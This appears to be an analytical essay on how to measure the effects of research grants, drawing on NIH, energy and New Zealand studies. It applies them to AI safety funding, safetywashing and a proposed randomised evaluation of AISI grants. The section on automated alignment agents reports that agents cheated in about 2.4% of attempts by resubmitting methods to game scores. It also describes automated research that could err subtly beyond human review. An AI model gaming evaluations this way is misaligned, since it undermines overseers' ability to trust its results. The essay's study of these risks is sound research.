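Comparing researchers who received a grant with researchers who did not usually exaggerates the grant's effect, because funders try to pick the better researchers, who would have published more anyway. Economists often deal with this by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line, a method called regression discontinuity. If there is money for 100 grants, the applicants ranked 100th and 101st are probably about equally good. If applicants just above the line later do much better than those just below it, the grant is the likely reason.

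In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for the standard NIH research grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. In their working paper of the same title (2007), NIH fellowships for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate also led to about one extra publication. This was an increase of about 20%, because these researchers published less to begin with.

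Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere, so the comparison was partly between researchers with an NIH grant and researchers with other funding. The 7% is therefore the added effect of winning that particular grant, and the $1.7 million is not the amount of research needed to produce one paper. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, makes a similar distinction. Research money as a whole clearly supports science, but it is much less clear what happens when a funder spends somewhat more or divides the money differently.

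In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied whole areas of research instead of individual scientists. About 180 NIH committees, each covering a scientific topic, score grant applications. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a group of diseases, then pays for its best-ranked applications until its budget runs out. Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's funding line and assumed that, by luck alone, half of a topic's applications in that range would succeed. If seven of a topic's ten applications near the line succeeded, the topic received two more grants than expected, largely by chance. At the average grant size of $1.6 million, those two grants were worth $3.2 million.

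They then counted later patents by private companies in related areas. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.37 and a 95% range from about zero to 5.4, so it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. A second method, which compared changes in funding within each area over time, gave a similar result with much less uncertainty, but it was less able to rule out that NIH had backed areas that were already promising.

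About half of the patents that built on NIH-funded research were for diseases other than the one the funding was meant for. Companies' total patenting in the related areas also rose, so public money did not simply replace work they would have done anyway.

### Grants to companies

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, also used the funding line to study US Department of Energy grants to small firms. The applications ran from 1995 to 2013 and covered renewable energy, energy efficiency and fossil fuels, according to her report for the Department of Energy (2019). A first-phase grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to an early draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). The grant also increased patents and revenue, and the effects were stronger for firms short of money.

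The larger second-phase grants achieved much less, with no measurable effect except a small increase in patents weighted by citations, according to Howell's summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of the first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, and Howell found signs that the weaker firms were more likely to apply.

### What carries over to AI

A safety fund should probably look for benefits outside the topic it paid for, as Azoulay and colleagues did. Work on interpretability might be most useful to people who design evaluations, and a funder that counted only interpretability papers would then miss much of what it had achieved.

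Winning a grant may also make more difference in AI safety than the 7% in medicine. Very few people decide who gets AI safety grants, so a rejected applicant may have no one else to ask for funding. But she might instead do similar work at an AI company with more computing power, in which case the grant would have made less difference. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without tracking what rejected applicants go on to do.

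Patents are a poor measure of the effects of funding AI safety research because researchers often publish a method so that anyone can use it, rather than patenting it as a drug company would with a product it hopes to sell. Venture capital has a similar weakness because it reflects expected profit. It would be a reasonable measure for a start-up that sells software for monitoring AI agents, but a method that prevents one rare disaster may never attract an investor.

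Howell's results give funders some reason to start with many small grants. However, the evidence comes from energy firms, and some safety experiments need a lot of computing power from the start. The finding that public research did not replace private research is also hard to apply to AI safety. Drug companies can sell products based on NIH research, whereas public safety research might replace research that an AI developer would otherwise do itself.

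### Papers and money in AI safety

The number of AI safety papers in a large archive of scientific preprints grew nearly elevenfold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, according to an analysis posted online in July 2026. The figures come from a search for safety terms, with each paper counted once.

Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest donor, gave about $82 million for technical safety in 2021 and between $28 million and $50 million in 2024, depending on how one counts. Meanwhile, the number of papers in the field rose sixfold. Governments and companies were spending more by 2024, and a grant made in 2021 might lead to papers in 2023 or 2024, so these figures do not show that donations have no effect.

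The analysis also compared each topic's funding with its number of papers, and its main conclusion was that the two rarely correspond. Interpretability was the extreme case, with about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. As a hypothetical example, if the average topic produced one paper for every $100,000, a topic with $1 million would be expected to produce ten, so 370 papers would give a ratio of 37.

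That ratio depends on how much money each topic received, and the data are too thin to show this. They contain only 79 grants and grant totals, worth about $764 million over roughly two decades. Just over $1 million of this is labelled as interpretability, but another $84 million or so has no specific topic, and some of it probably paid for interpretability too. The data also exclude companies' spending on their own researchers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published some of the best-known interpretability work. The $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, is excluded because it is not a grant. The ratio of 37 may therefore mostly reflect funding that the data omit or don't label by topic.

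The totals for evaluations, by contrast, are too high because they include the whole five-year budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which also pays for other work. The data also count promised budgets together with money already paid, so funding for evaluations appears to rise much more in 2024 and 2025 than actual spending did.

Searching for papers by keyword creates further errors. Researchers may start using a new term years after the work it describes began, and a broad term picks up papers that have little to do with safety. The search found 25 papers from 2021 on training models from human preferences and related methods, and 1,777 from 2025, mostly because the technique had become a routine part of engineering.

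Even perfect data of this kind would show only a correlation. A donor may fund a topic because it is neglected, and the topic then has a lot of money and few papers. Another may fund a topic because it is already popular, and the money then seems to have produced papers that would have been written anyway. To measure the effect of funding, researchers need something like the NIH's funding line, where chance plays a large part in who gets the money.

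### When a safety score measures general ability

A funder that cannot rely on the number of papers might check whether models score better on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed why these scores can mislead. The title refers to presenting a general improvement in ability as progress on safety.

The researchers gave about two dozen chat models 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. From the results they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For every safety test in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

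| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
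| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity part of WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues therefore learned little from ETHICS and TruthfulQA that they could not have learned from an ordinary ability test. They concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined were closely correlated with general ability. The negative correlations are more worrying, since they show dangers that grew as models improved.

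A high correlation does not prove that greater ability made the models safer, because the companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training. A test that measured nothing would have a low correlation, so a low correlation does not show that a test is good. The results describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and the correlations could be quite different for today's models.

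A rise in a safety score can still overstate what funded safety research achieved. Suppose a programme begins when the best models score 60 on a truthfulness test, and two years later they score 75. If better general ability would have taken them to 73 anyway, safety research accounts for at most two of the 15 points. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. Better evidence of a new method's effect comes from training the same model with and without it and testing both versions.

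### AI agents as safety researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a large set of tests of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. They tried to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it. After a second AI system approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then shared what they had learned and tried again, repeating this process for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

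The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 40% to 70% closed half of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on even one of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. This check could detect only losses of ability, but half an hour of training without a stronger teacher is unlikely to have made a model much more capable in general, so safetywashing is a poor explanation for the gains.

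For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But much of each fault could remain. In separate runs on sycophancy, the full set of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

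The agents had an advantage in this contest. They could learn from every failure, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw it tested. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents had a very low score to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

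They also ran a more realistic test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The score covers only the same ten faults. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, which makes both models.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, because another AI system checked for cheating and could have missed some cases.

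### People or computing power?

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128. If the chips for training doubled that, the total would be about $260, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. At $4 an hour, a funder with $600,000, the assumed yearly cost of one safety researcher at a company, could instead buy 150,000 hours of an agent's time.

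This suggests that computing power is the better purchase when a fault is well understood and good tests for it already exist. It also makes model credits more valuable to a laboratory with many such faults. But the public-good argument for government funding is weakest for this kind of work. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one established approach, so the results were mostly the kind of small improvement that Trout expects companies to make anyway. A developer can also run the same agents on its own models for very little money.

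People still have to decide what to test. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not carry over to other tests, so someone had to assemble several good tests for each fault. Some dangers have no test because they are rare or have not appeared yet. Chen and colleagues list this as a reason automated research might fail.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, such as whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. AI agents could make the same subtle error throughout such work without people or other agents noticing. A developer would then release a dangerous model while believing it to be safe. More computing power could make this worse by letting agents produce convincing research faster than anyone can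 review it.

A public funder should therefore spend much of its money on people who design tests, check automated research and study problems that nobody can yet measure. PierreChuzeville's limit on how fast the field can grow could be too low for research that agents can do, but the number of people able to check the agents' work would still limit the rest of the field.

### A test with the Alignment Project's finalists

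AISI could measure what its grants achieve by following both the 60 Alignment Project finalists who received grants and the 41 who did not. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, by Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, made a similar comparison for New Zealand's Marsden Fund. It compared funded and unfunded teams behind 1,263 proposals that reached the fund's second round between 2003 and 2008, taking account of each team's earlier publications and reviewers' ratings of its proposal.

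AISI would first publish what it planned to measure, so that nobody could pick the most flattering result later. In early 2029, three years after the awards, outside experts could score each team's best alignment work from 0 to 100. They would read it without names or acknowledgements, although they might recognise some of it. AISI could also count the people each team employs on alignment, try the team's methods on tests the team has not seen, and ask developers whether they use those methods.

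The main difficulty is the small number of teams. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist (its significance level). These two requirements correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula. The result is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the teams' scores vary:

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 2.80 × 0.203 = 0.57

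If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the grants would have to raise the average by about 8.5 points for the study to reliably detect an effect. That would lift a typical funded team above about 72% of the unfunded teams. An effect on adoption would be even harder to detect. If developers used the work of 10% of the unfunded teams, they would have to use the work of a little over 30% of the funded teams for the study to reliably detect a difference.

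If the teams' earlier records explained half of the variation in their later scores, allowing for those records would reduce the smallest detectable effect from 0.57 to 0.40. But if 40% of the rejected teams carried out the same project with money from another funder, the measured difference would shrink by 40%, and the smallest detectable true effect would rise from 0.57 to about 0.95. AISI would therefore need to ask every finalist about other grants.

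Small studies can easily give the false impression that grants do nothing. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) compared winners with unsuccessful applicants in two competitions for Russian medical researchers, one with 24 winners among 149 applicants and the other with 22 among 41. By the same formula, these groups were large enough to reveal only effects of at least about 0.62 and 0.88 standard deviations, respectively. Saygitov partly dealt with this by combining his data with studies from other countries. AISI should report the range of effects consistent with its results, not just whether they are statistically significant.

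### What a lottery would add

A comparison of the finalists would also be biased, because the selection board chose the 60 proposals it thought best. Adjusting for the board's scores would reduce this bias, but the scores may not reflect everything that influenced the decision.

Drawing lots would remove this bias. In the first round, for example, the board could have funded the 40 strongest proposals, rejected the 21 weakest and drawn 20 winners at random from the 40 in between. AISI would still have made 60 grants. Any systematic difference between the winners and losers of the draw would then come from the grant.

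The NIH evidence suggests that this would reduce quality very little. Azoulay and colleagues examined 8,704 funded grants close to the funding line and found no significant link between a grant's rank and its later publications or patents. They also cite a study of all funded NIH grants, in which better review scores were associated with better results. Reviewers can apparently tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't accurately rank proposals of similar quality.

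A lottery does not solve the problem of small numbers, as the same formula shows.

| Comparison | Funded | Not funded | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finalists | 60 | 41 | 0.57 |
| All of the roughly 800 applicants | 60 | 740 | 0.38 |
| Lottery among 40 near-equals | 20 | 20 | 0.89 |
| The same lottery in five rounds | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |

Including every applicant would make the bias much greater, because most of them failed at the first stage. The lottery gives a fairer comparison, although one round could detect only a very large effect. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which might still justify the grants, AISI would need about 390 teams in each group, or nearly twenty such rounds. Funders in several countries could reach that number sooner by using the same rules and outcome measures and combining their results.

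The AI Security Institute (AISI) would have to announce the lottery before inviting applications. Chance already affects who falls just below a funding line, though some applicants might object to losing a lottery. *Scientific Grant Funding*, which recommends randomised trials of grant programmes, argues that stricter evaluation would probably also improve the proposals that funders choose. AISI's other planned academic grants could include a lottery.

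A lottery could also help decide how to divide funding between researchers and computing power. AISI could choose 60 projects in the usual way, then randomly give half of them the salary of an extra researcher and the other half computing time of the same value. Teams would have less reason to object because they would all receive something. With 30 projects in each group, the study could detect only differences of about 0.72 standard deviations or more, but the question is changing so quickly that a rough answer in two years may be more useful than a precise one in ten.
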